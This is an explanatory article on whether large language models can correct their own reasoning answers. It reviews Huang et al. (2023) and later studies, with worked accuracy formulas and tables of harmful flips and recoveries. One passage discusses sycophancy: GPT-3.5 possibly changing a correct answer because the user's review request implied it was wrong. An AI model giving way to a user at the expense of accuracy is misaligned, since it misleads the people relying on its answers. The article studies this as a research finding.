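# Self-correction prompts that turn correct answers wrong: Huang et al. (2023) and related findings

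## Asking a model to check its own answer, and how to count the result

In research on large language models (the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), self-correction means having a model revise an answer it has already given. It needs no new training, only another message or two, and by 2023 several research groups had built methods around it. That October, Huang, Chen and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) that revision often made answers to reasoning problems worse.

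The appendix to Huang et al. (2023) gives a full example of a correct answer turned wrong. Terry eats 2 yogurts a day, 4 yogurts cost $5.00, and the problem is to find how much he spends over 30 days. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, correctly calculated that he spends $2.50 a day, or $75.00 in total. The researchers then sent a second message: "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer." GPT-3.5 replied: "Upon reviewing my previous answer, I realized that I made a mistake". It again correctly calculated that Terry spends $2.50 a day, but multiplied this by 15, the number of four-yogurt sets he needs, instead of 30, and got $37.50. The third message was: "Based on the problems you found, improve your answer." GPT-3.5 apologised, repeated the multiplication and gave $37.50 as its final answer.

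Writing out the units shows that GPT-3.5 multiplied the price per day by the number of sets. Fifteen sets at $5.00 a set cost $75, and so do thirty days at $2.50 a day. The model's review contained every figure needed to confirm the first answer.

### The three-step prompt

Huang and colleagues took this procedure (answer, review, answer again) and most of its wording from *Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks* (Kim, Baldi and McAleer, 2023), which had proposed it as a general way to improve a model's output. The instruction to "find problems" in the review step implies that there are some, so a model that follows it literally has to come up with one.

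GPT-3.5 did not always do so. In another appendix example, it correctly counted 260 sheep in three cities, received the same instruction, went through the sum again and kept its answer. In a third, the same instruction led it to correct a wrong answer. The problem asked for the cost of gift bags at $2 each for a party with 16 invited guests. It gave a figure of 0.75 bags per invited guest, which already allowed for the quarter of the guests who would not turn up. GPT-3.5 first subtracted the absent guests a second time and answered $18. On review, it wrongly called the 0.75 figure its own mistake, although the problem supplies it, and wrote that the absent guests still had to be taken into account. It then multiplied 16 guests by the three quarters who would come, which is the same sum as 16 times 0.75, and got 12 bags and $24, the correct answer.

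In all three cases GPT-3.5 had only the problem and its own earlier text to work from. Huang and colleagues named this setting intrinsic self-correction, in which a model reviews and revises its own answer with no new information from outside. The instruction to review does come from outside, but it carries no information about yogurt or about whether $75 was right, because the experimenters would have sent the same sentence after any answer.

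External feedback is information the model did not produce itself, such as an error message from a program it wrote, a page from a search engine, or a correction from an expert. If the experimenters had run the yogurt sum through a calculator and given GPT-3.5 the result, that would have been external feedback. Much of the confusion in this literature comes from using "self-correction" for correction both with and without external feedback. Huang and colleagues concentrated on the intrinsic kind, without external feedback, because good feedback is often unavailable in practice and the model then has to judge its own answer.

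GPT-3.5's apologies may also reflect sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or give way to the user at the expense of accuracy. The instruction to find problems came in a user message, and a model may give way to a user who seems to doubt its answer. Human preferences may encourage this tendency, since *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that people sometimes preferred a convincing answer that agreed with their misconception to a truthful one that corrected it. We can't tell from the transcript alone whether GPT-3.5 made a mistake while checking its answer or changed the answer because the message implied that it should.

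### Why researchers expected a review to help

People usually improve their drafts by revising them, and *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to language models. One model writes a draft, comments on it and rewrites it, repeating the process if needed. The paper illustrates the idea with an email that starts as "Send me the data ASAP" and becomes polite when revised. It reports large gains on tasks such as writing dialogue, but on school mathematics the gain was between zero and 0.2 percentage points for each of the three models tested. The paper attributes this to the models' failure to notice errors, since ChatGPT's comment on 94% of its own maths answers was that everything looked good.

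Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) also provided some direct evidence in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They trained OpenAI models to criticise summaries and found that the larger models could use their own criticisms to write better summaries, while small ones could not. This suggested that the skill would improve as models got larger. But these models had learned to criticise from examples that people wrote for the purpose, and an omission in a summary is a different kind of error from a wrong answer to a sum.

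The more theoretical argument was that checking an answer is easier than finding one. Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*, trace this belief to computational complexity, the study of how much work problems require. In graph colouring, a standard example, the task is to colour the points of a network with a limited number of colours so that no two connected points match. Finding such a colouring can take a very long search, but checking one takes a single pass along the connections.

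Huang and colleagues asked why, if a model can correct itself, "doesn't it simply offer the correct answer in its initial attempt?" One possible explanation is that checking an answer can be computationally easier than finding one, so a solver that fails to find the right answer may still recognise a wrong one. But this explanation holds only if checking is easier for a language model as well as for a conventional program. Stechly and colleagues doubted that it was. They argued that if a model works by something like approximate retrieval of text it has seen, the formal difficulty of a task should have little bearing on how well the model does it.

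They tested this on 100 small graphs with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. GPT-4 coloured 16 of the graphs correctly in a single attempt, but only one when it also checked and criticised its own colourings for up to 15 rounds. It produced a correct colouring for 40 of the graphs at some point, but its checks never identified any of these as correct. In 39 of those cases it reported clashes that did not exist, and the search moved on. In a separate test, they showed GPT-4 a correct colouring of each graph, and it accepted 2 of the 100. These results cover one kind of puzzle and one model from 2023, so they are weak evidence about models in general. They do show that a problem can be easy to check without being easy for a language model to check, and that a faulty checker throws away good answers when it has the power to overrule them.

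### Four outcomes and two rates

Whether a review is worth doing depends on how often it makes correct answers wrong and how often it corrects wrong ones. Each question in an experiment is answered before and after the review, and either answer may be right or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes. A correct answer may stay correct, as with the sheep, or become wrong, as with the yogurt, which is a harmful flip. A wrong answer may become correct, as with the gift bags, which is a recovery, or it may stay wrong. It counts as staying wrong even if the model replaces one mistake with another.

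Only harmful flips and recoveries change the score. Comparing accuracy before and after the check therefore shows the difference between their counts, but not how many of each occurred. For example, a model that makes 5 recoveries and 5 harmful flips ends with the score it started with, just as if it had changed nothing.

Three quantities describe what happens. Let a be the initial accuracy, the share of questions the model answers correctly before any review. Let r, the recovery rate, be the share of initially wrong answers that become correct, and let h, the harm rate, be the share of initially correct answers that become wrong. The two rates have different denominators, and the rest of the argument turns on that. Wrong answers make up a share 1 − a of all questions, so recoveries add (1 − a)r to the accuracy. Correct answers make up a share a, so harmful flips take away ah. Hence

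change in accuracy = (1 − a)r − ah.

The change is zero when (1 − a)r = ah. Multiplying out gives r = a(r + h), and so

break-even accuracy = r / (r + h).

A review raises the score when initial accuracy is below that level and lowers it when initial accuracy is above. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) gives the first formula in this form, and *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) gives the second for models that a user challenges.

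Suppose a review corrects 40% of wrong answers and makes 4% of correct ones wrong. This looks favorable, since the recovery rate is ten times the harm rate. The table applies these rates to two models, each answering 1,000 questions.

| | Initial accuracy 70% | Initial accuracy 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, kept | 672 | 912 |
| Harmful flips | 28 | 38 |
| Recoveries | 120 | 20 |
| Wrong, still wrong | 180 | 30 |
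| Accuracy after review | 79.2% | 93.2% |
| Change | +9.2 points | −1.8 points |

The break-even accuracy is 0.40 / 0.44, or 90.9%, and one model is above it and the other below. The stronger model starts with 950 correct answers and 50 wrong ones, so it loses 38 answers (4% of 950) and recovers only 20 (40% of 50). A model that is usually right can therefore lose accuracy even if it rarely spoils a correct answer. At 95% accuracy, a review raises the score only if the recovery rate is more than 19 times the harm rate, and at 99% it must be more than 99 times.

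Measured rates show the same effect. In *Confidence v.s. Critique*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested eleven models on a standard set of school maths problems, using a mild form of review that only repeated the question. Llama3-8B, a small model from Meta, changed 8.3% of its correct answers to wrong ones and corrected 44.9% of its wrong answers. For GPT-4 Turbo, the rates were 3.2% and 23.9%. Yet accuracy rose from 71.0% to 78.1% for Llama3-8B and fell from 93.6% to 92.1% for GPT-4 Turbo. These rates imply break-even starting accuracies of about 84% for Llama3-8B, which started well below that point, and 88% for GPT-4 Turbo, which started well above it. With GPT-4 Turbo's rates, Llama3-8B would still have gained nearly 5 points.

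Review does not hurt every strong model. In the same tests, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, rose from 95.7% to 95.9%. The model repaired only 7.5% of its errors, but it spoiled only about one correct answer in a thousand, which puts its break-even accuracy near 99%. The formula shows that recovery rate alone is not enough to judge a review.

We also shouldn't expect r to stay constant as a improves, because the questions a strong model still gets wrong are likely to be hard, and a second attempt may fare no better than the first. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) compared three models and found that the most accurate, a DeepSeek model that was right 94% of the time, had the lowest recovery rate, 16.7%. GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its errors and a Claude model 29.1%. Three models are too few to establish a trend. But with the DeepSeek model's figures, a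 review breaks even only if it turns no more than about 1.1% of correct answers wrong, which is far stricter than the 4% in the worked example might suggest.

Some methods repeat the review several times. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) extends the accounting to this case by assuming that both rates stay constant from round to round, which its experiments supported. Repeated review then moves the score towards the break-even accuracy, whether it starts above or below that level. In the worked example, the weaker model rises from 70% to 79.2% and then 84.4%, while the stronger one falls from 95% to 93.2% and then 92.2%. Both are approaching 90.9%, so more rounds would not bring the stronger model back to 95%.

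Extra rounds also cost money, which raises the standard a review has to meet. The three-step prompt takes three model calls, while a plain question takes one, and those three calls could instead produce three separate attempts at the problem. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, developed this idea into self-consistency, a method that samples several independent answers to one question and takes the most common. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in the survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, distinguish it from self-correction because the model never revises anything, and treat it as a competing method that a review method should outperform.

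## Huang et al. (2023): published methods re-run without the answer key

Before October 2023, two research groups had reported that language models got better at reasoning problems when they reviewed their answers. Huang and colleagues repeated those tests in two ways. They first followed the original procedure, in which the experimenters compared each answer with the answer key and asked for a revision only if the answer was wrong. Then they had the model review every answer, without using the key.

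The researchers used three standard question sets. GSM8K's test set has 1,319 school maths problems like the one about yogurt. CommonSenseQA has 1,221 everyday-knowledge questions with five options each. HotpotQA asks questions that require facts from several documents, which the models had to supply from memory, and the test used 100 of these. GPT-3.5 answered all the questions. To save money, the researchers gave GPT-4, its successor GPT-4-Turbo, and Llama-2-70b, an open model from Meta, random samples of 200 questions each from GSM8K and CommonSenseQA and 100 from HotpotQA. Each model reviewed its answers at most twice.

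### How the answer key entered the original tests

Kim and colleagues designed their three-step method, Recursive Criticism and Improvement (RCI), mainly for models that operate web pages, but they also tested it on eight sets of reasoning questions. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose on all eight, including from 78.4% to 85.4% on GSM8K and from 53.2% to 68.1% on CommonSenseQA. The researchers explain in an appendix that they used the correct label "to decide when to stop the RCI loop". They never showed the model the label, but they stopped asking it to review its answer once that answer matched.

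Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, built a more elaborate loop. A model attempts a task and an evaluator scores the attempt. If the attempt fails, the model writes a note about what went wrong and reads its recent notes before trying again. On 100 HotpotQA questions, the evaluator compared each answer with the key and reported success or failure. The model retried only the questions it had failed, and stopped retrying a question after three consecutive failures. Shinn and colleagues reported a 20% improvement on HotpotQA.

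In both tests, the experimenters used the known correct answer as an oracle label, meaning that they used it to decide whether the model should revise. This makes harmful flips impossible, because they never ask the model to review a correct answer. The harm rate h is therefore zero, and the change in accuracy from the previous section reduces to (1 − a)r. This cannot be negative, even for a model that would spoil every correct answer it reviewed. The label also makes "Find problems with your answer" a fair instruction, because the experimenters send it only after wrong answers.

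On a multiple-choice test, we can measure how much the label contributes by replacing the model's review with blind guessing. GPT-3.5 first answered 75.8% of the CommonSenseQA questions correctly, leaving 24.2% wrong. Each wrong answer leaves four other options, one of them correct, so two guesses without repeats find it half the time. Guessing would add 12.1 points and bring accuracy to 87.9%. With the label, GPT-3.5's two rounds of review reached 89.7%, 1.8 points higher than guessing. GPT-4's review with the label raised its accuracy from 82.0% to 85.5%, while guessing would have raised it to 91.0%. Four guesses would give any model a perfect score. An early version of Huang and colleagues' paper also compares review with guessing.

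The guessing argument doesn't apply to GSM8K, where the answer can be any number. Label-guided review raised GPT-3.5's score there from 75.9% to 84.3%, so the model found the right answer to about a third of the problems it had first got wrong. Shinn and colleagues found that plain retries, without the notes, solved none of the questions the model had failed at first, so the notes evidently helped it reach new answers. But in all these tests the experimenters used the key to decide which answers needed replacing. A user with a maths problem doesn't have the key, and would have little need for the model if they did. In programming, a user can get external feedback by running the code against tests.

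### Results without the key

The table gives Huang and colleagues' results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, as percentages of questions answered correctly.

| Model and question set | First answer | Two rounds, with key | One round, no key | Two rounds, no key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
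| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

Every score that rose in the column with the answer key fell below its starting value after two rounds without the key. Llama-2-70b's accuracy on GSM8K dropped even more, from 62.0% to 36.5%.

Some of these losses don't mean much. GPT-3.5's drop on HotpotQA is a single question. Its 1.2-point drop on GSM8K is close to random variation. When the researchers ran an earlier version of GPT-3.5 on GSM8K nine times without review, its scores had a standard deviation of 0.9 points. GPT-4's drop on CommonSenseQA is four questions out of 200.

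GPT-4's loss on GSM8K is harder to attribute to chance. The model started with 191 correct answers out of 200 and ended with 178. Even if it corrected all nine of its wrong answers, it must have turned 22 correct answers wrong. If changes in either direction had been equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 3% of the time. With fewer corrections, the probability would be even lower.

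GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA fell 37.7 points in one round, a drop far too large to be noise. The model must have abandoned at least half of the answers it had right.

Kim and colleagues later confirmed the pattern for their own method. The November 2023 version of their paper includes a run of RCI without the label. Accuracy fell on seven of the eight question sets and rose by 0.4 points on the other. It fell from 78.0% to 72.8% on GSM8K and from 64.6% to 46.1% on CommonSenseQA. Accuracy on GSM8K also fell, from 80.3% to 71.7%, when the model was first asked to reason step by step, with worked examples to copy. This is good evidence because it comes from the people who proposed the method.

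The size of the loss depends heavily on the model, even between versions of GPT-3.5. Huang and colleagues chose the June 2023 version because the March version "almost always believes its initial response is correct". A model that rarely changes its answers gains little from a review, but it can't lose much either. The collapse on CommonSenseQA happened in one 2023 model that was unusually prone to changing its answers, so we shouldn't expect other models to lose half their correct answers.

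### Why the answers got worse

Huang and colleagues sorted GPT-3.5's answers by how they changed over the two rounds. On GSM8K, the model kept 74.7% of its first answers and changed about 330 of 1,319. It turned correct answers wrong only about 16 more times than it turned wrong answers correct, so nearly all of the changes either offset each other or replaced one wrong answer with another.

GPT-3.5 changed its answers more often on CommonSenseQA, which the researchers attribute to wrong options that tend to be loosely relevant to the question. One question asks what a fencing thrust with a sharp sword towards a person would result in. GPT-3.5 correctly chose "puncture wound". When told to find problems with its answer, it wrote that fencers in a controlled match use blunted swords and switched to "competition", even though the sword in the question was sharp. Maths problems give the model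 less reason to switch, because it is harder to make a wrong number look plausible with a story like this.

The researchers offer two explanations. The first is that the models can't reliably tell whether their own reasoning is right. If so, they have no good basis for deciding which answers to keep, which the published methods had used the label to decide. The second is that a well-trained model given a good question should already produce its best answer, so a further message that contains nothing about the problem can only pull it towards a different one.

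The second explanation is too strong if it means that a model's first answer is the best it can give. Self-consistency with nine answers to each GSM8K problem raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 76.7% to 88.2%, so the model could often produce a better answer than its first. But the narrower claim, that the review message itself pushes the model to change its answer, is plausible and easy to test by rewording the message.

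### Whether neutral wording fixes it

In *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024) replied to Huang and colleagues. Their main objection was that asking a model to "find problems" implies its answer is faulty, and that a fair test needs wording that favours neither keeping nor changing the answer. They also objected that Huang and colleagues had run GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at a temperature of 1. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. At zero, a model always picks the word it rates most likely, so Liu and colleagues expected fewer accidental changes of answer.

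Their argument about wording starts with a prompt that makes a model change some answers at random. Every correct answer the model changes becomes wrong, but on five-option questions only one in four of the wrong answers it changes becomes right. A model that is right 76% of the time and changes 10% of its answers at random loses 7.6 percentage points and gains 0.6. Random changes break even at 20% accuracy, the score expected from guessing among five options, so they hurt any model that does better.

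Liu and colleagues then compared three wordings at temperature zero. The first was the original "find problems" prompt. The second asked whether the answer was correct and, if not, where the logic went wrong. The third asked the model to verify whether the response gave "the most appropriate answer" and then answer the original question again. The table shows the results for a later version of GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA, where it started with 75.9% correct. The break-even accuracies are calculated from their counts.

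| Review wording | Harmful flips | Recoveries | Accuracy after review | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find problems | 149 | 32 | 66.3% | 40% |
| Is it correct, and if not, where is it wrong? | 57 | 16 | 72.6% | 47% |
| Is it the most appropriate answer? | 11 | 12 | 76.0% | 77% |

The prompt's wording matters a great deal. The third prompt removed more than 90% of the harmful flips but also most of the recoveries, and reviewing 1,221 answers produced a net gain of one correct answer.

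The same counts complicate the claim that models can't judge their own answers. Under the leading "find problems" prompt, GPT-3.5 changed 26% of its wrong answers and 16% of its correct ones. Under the third prompt, it changed 10% of the wrong ones and about 1% of the correct ones. So it could partly distinguish wrong answers from correct ones, but did so less well under the leading prompt. It was much worse at finding the right replacement. Under all three prompts, fewer than half of the wrong answers it changed became correct.

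Temperature made less difference than the prompt. With the "find problems" prompt, GPT-3.5 lost 7.6 points at temperature zero and 8.8 at temperature 1. With the neutral prompt, it gained 0.1 points at zero and lost 1.9 at 1. Kim and colleagues' run without labels also used temperature zero, and it lost 18 points on CommonSenseQA. A low temperature removes some accidental changes, but accuracy still falls when the prompt tells the model to find problems.

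Across six question sets, the neutral prompt at temperature zero raised average accuracy for all four of the main models that Liu and colleagues tested, by between 0.6 and 1.1 points. GPT-4-Turbo had a larger gain on 200 CommonSenseQA questions, going from 81.0% to 84.5% by correcting seven wrong answers and turning no correct ones wrong. But 81.0% was a low start for this model. At a temperature of 0.3, its first answers scored 86.5%, and the review didn't raise that score. The larger gain may mostly have come from correcting an unlucky first set of answers.

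Huang and colleagues also tried neutral prompts. GPT-3.5 started at 75.9% accuracy on GSM8K. After two rounds, it scored 75.4% with a prompt that asked it to determine whether its answer was correct, and 74.4% with one that asked it to verify the answer and explain. When they used neutral prompts with GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 at temperature zero, accuracy still fell, by amounts that varied with the wording.

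These results conflict less than the two titles suggest. Liu and colleagues would not count every even-handed prompt as neutral, because they think the words "correct" and "incorrect" are enough to sway a model. Their second prompt, which sounds balanced to a person, lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA by more than three points. Both groups found that ordinary, reasonable-sounding requests for a review can lower accuracy. They disagree about whether very careful wording raises it instead, and the reported gains are about one point.

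Huang and colleagues also thought it entirely plausible that a better prompt would help on a particular test, but finding one means trying prompts and seeing which score well, which again requires the answer key. The same effort could go into improving the original question, which would need only one model call. This is a fair point about the extra model calls a review takes, but it doesn't support the broader claim in their title, because using a ready-made prompt on new questions is still intrinsic self-correction.

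### Multi-agent debate and Self-Refine

Huang and colleagues also re-examined two methods that had not relied on an answer key in the same way. The first was multi-agent debate, which Du and colleagues had proposed earlier in 2023. Several copies of one model answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. Du and colleagues had reported large gains using 100 GSM8K problems. Huang and colleagues ran the same prompt on all 1,319 problems, with three copies of GPT-3.5, and compared debate with self-consistency using the same number of responses.

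| Responses per problem | Debate | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | 82.5% |
| 6 | 83.2% (one round) | 85.3% |
| 9 | 83.0% (two rounds) | 88.2% |

A single answer scored 76.7%, so the debate did help. But voting among three independent answers achieved almost all of that gain with a third as many calls as the full debate. The second round of debate added nothing, while further independent answers kept raising the score. Huang and colleagues concluded that debate works as a kind of vote, in which the models settle on an answer by reading each other's answers instead of by counting them. That fits the numbers. Debate may do worse because the copies' answers are no longer independent once they have read each other's work, so a shared mistake can spread. The first row matters most for anyone considering a single review, because the three-step prompt also takes three calls and gained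 nothing on the same problems.

The second method was Madaan and colleagues' Self-Refine, which Huang and colleagues tested on a writing task. The model had to write a coherent text using 20 to 30 given words, and was scored on the share it used. Madaan and colleagues had reported a rise from 44.0% to 67.0%. But their first prompt never told the model to use all the words, leaving it to infer this from examples. The requirement became clear only after the first draft, when the feedback prompt asked which words were missing.

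Huang and colleagues wrote a new first prompt with an explicit instruction to write a paragraph including "*ALL*" of the words. One call with this prompt scored 81.8%, well above Self-Refine's score with seven calls. When they applied the Self-Refine prompts to these better drafts, the score fell to 75.1%. The fall is weaker evidence than the 81.8%, because many of the refined outputs were in the wrong format and the researchers had to generate them again, which suggests that the old prompts suited the new drafts badly. The score also doesn't measure how well the text reads. Still, most of the original gain came from supplying an instruction that the first prompt had lacked, and including it from the start took fewer calls and worked better.

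This case also explains an exception the researchers allow. They accept earlier findings that a model can revise its own text to change the style or make it safer, although they tested neither. Listing in advance everything that could make a reply harmful is hard, and a second look at a finished draft can catch problems that a general instruction missed. A model may also recognise a rude sentence more easily than a mistake in its own arithmetic. Their negative results cover questions with one correct answer, where "review your answer" adds no standard that the original question lacked.

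## Later tests of review prompts, and what they mean for self-refinement

Huang and colleagues tested four models from 2023. Three years later, Zhang ran a similar experiment on 29 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model answered questions and then reviewed every answer once, without seeing the correct answers. The questions came from GSM8K, BoolQ (3,270 yes/no questions about short passages), and Corr2Cause (2,246 questions about whether a list of correlations supports a causal claim). Not every model took all three tests, so there were 82 combinations of model and question set.

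Review lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause. Many of these losses were tiny, with 12 of the 20 on BoolQ under one point. The largest was Devstral-2's fall on BoolQ from 91.4% to 30.5%. That is worse than guessing, so the model must have either reversed most of its answers or written replies that the scoring program couldn't read, which Zhang counts as wrong.

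The largest gain on GSM8K was also suspicious, because the model's starting score was very low. Llama-3.1-8B rose 25.5 points, from 17.4% to 43.0%, with 381 recoveries and 44 harmful flips among its 230 initially correct answers, a harm rate of 19.1%. Its predecessor, Llama3-8B, scored 71.0% on GSM8K in Yang and colleagues' tests. Qwen2.5-7B also started low in Zhang's tests, at 21.7%, while *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) reports 88.7% for the same model on 150 GSM8K problems when it reasoned step by step.

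The likely cause is how the models gave their first answers. In one GSM8K run that Zhang documents in detail, the model could write at most 256 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Mirzaei's step-by-step answers from Qwen2.5-7B averaged 291 tokens, so a limit of 256 would have cut many of them off. A review can look very effective if it mostly gives the model another chance to finish, though Zhang doesn't say that every model had this limit.

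Corr2Cause has a different problem. One Llama and two Qwen models all scored exactly 84.77% before review, probably because each gave the same answer to nearly every question. No model scored above 85.3% before or after review. Qwen3-Coder's rise from 56.1% to 83.7% may therefore have happened only because the review, which asked whether the evidence supported the claim, made it answer "no" more often.

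The BoolQ results are the most trustworthy, because nearly all the models started above 80% accuracy. Zhang also used BoolQ to compare five review wordings on 11 models, with the first answers held fixed. Two wordings encouraged the model to keep its answer, two to switch, and one was neutral. All five lowered average accuracy, the neutral one least. Stronger encouragement to switch added more harmful flips than recoveries. The neutral wording told the model not to change its answer unless the passage clearly contradicted it, so Liu and colleagues might not have called it neutral.

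### Choosing which answers to review

When Llama-3.1-70B reviewed all its answers on BoolQ, it corrected 122 wrong answers but made 159 correct ones wrong, a net loss of 37. Keeping only the corrections would have gained 122. Zhang tried to get closer to that result with a gate, a small statistical model that looks at the first answer and predicts whether a review will help. It uses signs such as the probability the model gave its own words, the answer's length and whether the format is right. Training the gate requires questions with known answers, but using it doesn't. The gate also saves money because the model writes only the reviews that the gate approves.

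On BoolQ, reviewing every answer lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while reviewing only the answers the gate selected raised it to 86.0%. On Corr2Cause, reviewing every answer raised Qwen3-Coder's accuracy by 27.6 points, but using the gate left it at the original 56.1%.

Across all runs, gating beat both keeping every answer and reviewing every answer in 19 of 25 cases on BoolQ, but in only 5 of 28 on GSM8K and 5 of 25 on Corr2Cause. The median gain over the first answers was half a point or less on each dataset. Zhang calls these results exploratory because the surviving records don't confirm that every gate was tested on questions outside its training data. Selective review looks worth trying based on these results, but a builder would have to test it separately for each model and task.

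### Tasks with answers that are easy to check

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) found much more consistent gains. They expected review to help when a model can check its answer against explicit rules, and their clearest example is Boolean satisfiability (SAT). The model must set variables to true or false so that every clause in a formula holds, where one clause might require that x14 or x19 be true. Like a graph colouring, a solution can be hard to find but is easy to check, one clause at a time.

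GPT-4 could not check its own graph colourings in 2023, but newer models did far better at reviewing their own answers to Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problems. On 234 formulas, review raised Mistral Large's score from 34.6% to 65.0%, Claude Haiku 4.5's from 75.6% to 93.6%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97% to 100%.

Stav and colleagues report harmful flips as a share of all questions. This share was at most 2.1% on SAT but reached 13.25% on the other two sets, BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level academic questions. But a model with few correct answers can't have many harmful flips, and the harm rates differ much more between SAT and the other two sets.

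| Model | SAT: harm rate | SAT: recovery rate | HLE: harm rate | HLE: recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6% | 50% | 63% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 74% | 77% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 1% | 68% | 63% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1% | 58% | 52% | 19% |
| Gemini Pro (3 on SAT, 2.5 on HLE) | 0% | 100% | 27% | 16% |

On HLE, Claude Haiku lost about three quarters of its correct answers, yet its score rose from 11.0% to 13.5%. It started below its break-even accuracy of about 14%. With so few correct answers to lose, nearly any changes to its answers could have raised the score. The gain was also only five questions out of 200, which could easily be chance.

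The prompts in the paper's appendix raise a further doubt about the gain on BBEH. The first prompt called the model a "precise short-answer engine" and asked for an exact short string or a single letter, while the revision prompt said that it "may think step by step". Some of the gain may therefore come simply from allowing the model to reason. This objection doesn't apply to HLE, where the first prompt already asked for step-by-step reasoning. The first SAT prompt also allowed analysis, although only the review prompt told the model to check each clause.

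The same flaw affects an analysis of BBEH's 23 tasks. Stav and colleagues had two language models rate how much reasoning each task needs and how easy its answers are to check. Review raised scores by 16.2 points on logic-grid puzzles and lowered them by 4.3 on movie recommendations. Gains correlated with both the reasoning ratings (0.54) and the ease-of-checking ratings (0.65). If the first prompt discouraged reasoning, a second attempt should help most on tasks that need a lot of it, which could explain the first correlation. The correlation with ease of checking is harder to explain this way, because the two ratings were only weakly related.

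Stav and colleagues didn't compare review with using the same amount of compute for more first attempts, so the gains don't show that review was the best use of that compute. On SAT, it would also be easier to check each answer with a few lines of code, which can do so perfectly, and have the model try again whenever the check fails.

Review can also go wrong when there is no single correct answer. In the word game Codenames, where a player gives a one-word clue for several target words, Claude Haiku changed its clue in 98.7% of reviews and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. A revision rate that high is an easy warning sign to check because measuring it doesn't require an answer key.

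### Why a wrong answer is hard to repair

To repair its own answer, a model has to find the mistake and then produce something better. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2024) tested these abilities separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. The models generally struggled to find logical mistakes, even clear-cut ones. When they were given the location of the mistake, their accuracy rose on all five reasoning tasks. A small classifier trained on other kinds of problems found mistakes better than a prompted large model did. These results suggest that self-correction fails mostly because models struggle to find their errors.

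In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that seeing a wrong answer itself lowers a model's accuracy. They gave 11 models a problem with an incorrect draft solution, told them to check the draft step by step, and asked for a correct solution. They compared the results with fresh attempts at the same problems. The table gives accuracy on hard problems from two American mathematics contests, the AIME and the Harvard–MIT tournament (HMMT).

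| Model | AIME 2025, fresh | AIME 2025, wrong draft | HMMT 2025, fresh | HMMT 2025, wrong draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 81.7% | 91.1% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2% | 90.4% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8% | 55.3% | 61.0% | 48.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 18.8% | 58.6% | 20.5% |
| Nemotron-32B | 78.4% | 61.5% | 80.4% | 65.5% |

Most of the open models lost 10 to 20 points on competition mathematics. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost much less, and sometimes nothing. Each contest had only 10 to 21 problems, so the small losses for these two models are uncertain even with 16 attempts per problem.

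These figures show how a wrong draft lowers a model's chance of reaching the right answer. GPT-OSS-20B solved about half of the AIME problems when it started from scratch, but fewer than a fifth when it was given a wrong solution. A model with a wrong answer may do better to discard it than to repair it. The figures don't measure the net effect of a review, because they cover only wrong drafts, and correct drafts generally helped.

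Cheng and colleagues looked for the cause with the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with arithmetic operations to make 24. They represented each solution as a tree of operations and counted the edits needed to turn one tree into another. Solutions that the models wrote after seeing a wrong draft were closer to that draft than solutions written without seeing it. The models tended to follow the draft's steps rather than simply copy its final answer.

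Accuracy still fell substantially on nearly every task when the researchers told the models outright that the draft was wrong. In cases where a model had itself correctly judged the draft to be wrong, the Nemotron models recovered most of the loss and sometimes beat their fresh attempts, but GPT-OSS-20B still did badly. Finding the error is therefore not the only obstacle, at least for some models. This is compatible with the result from Tyen and colleagues, because they showed their models which step was faulty instead of only saying that the draft was wrong.

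Training can reduce the effect. Cheng and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B to start from scratch whenever it judged a draft wrong. Its accuracy when given a wrong draft rose from 17.5% to 40.6% on AIME 2024, still short of the 51.9% it reached without one. The gain was only about two points on AIME 2025. The trained model also made worse use of correct drafts.

### Refinement against fresh attempts at equal cost

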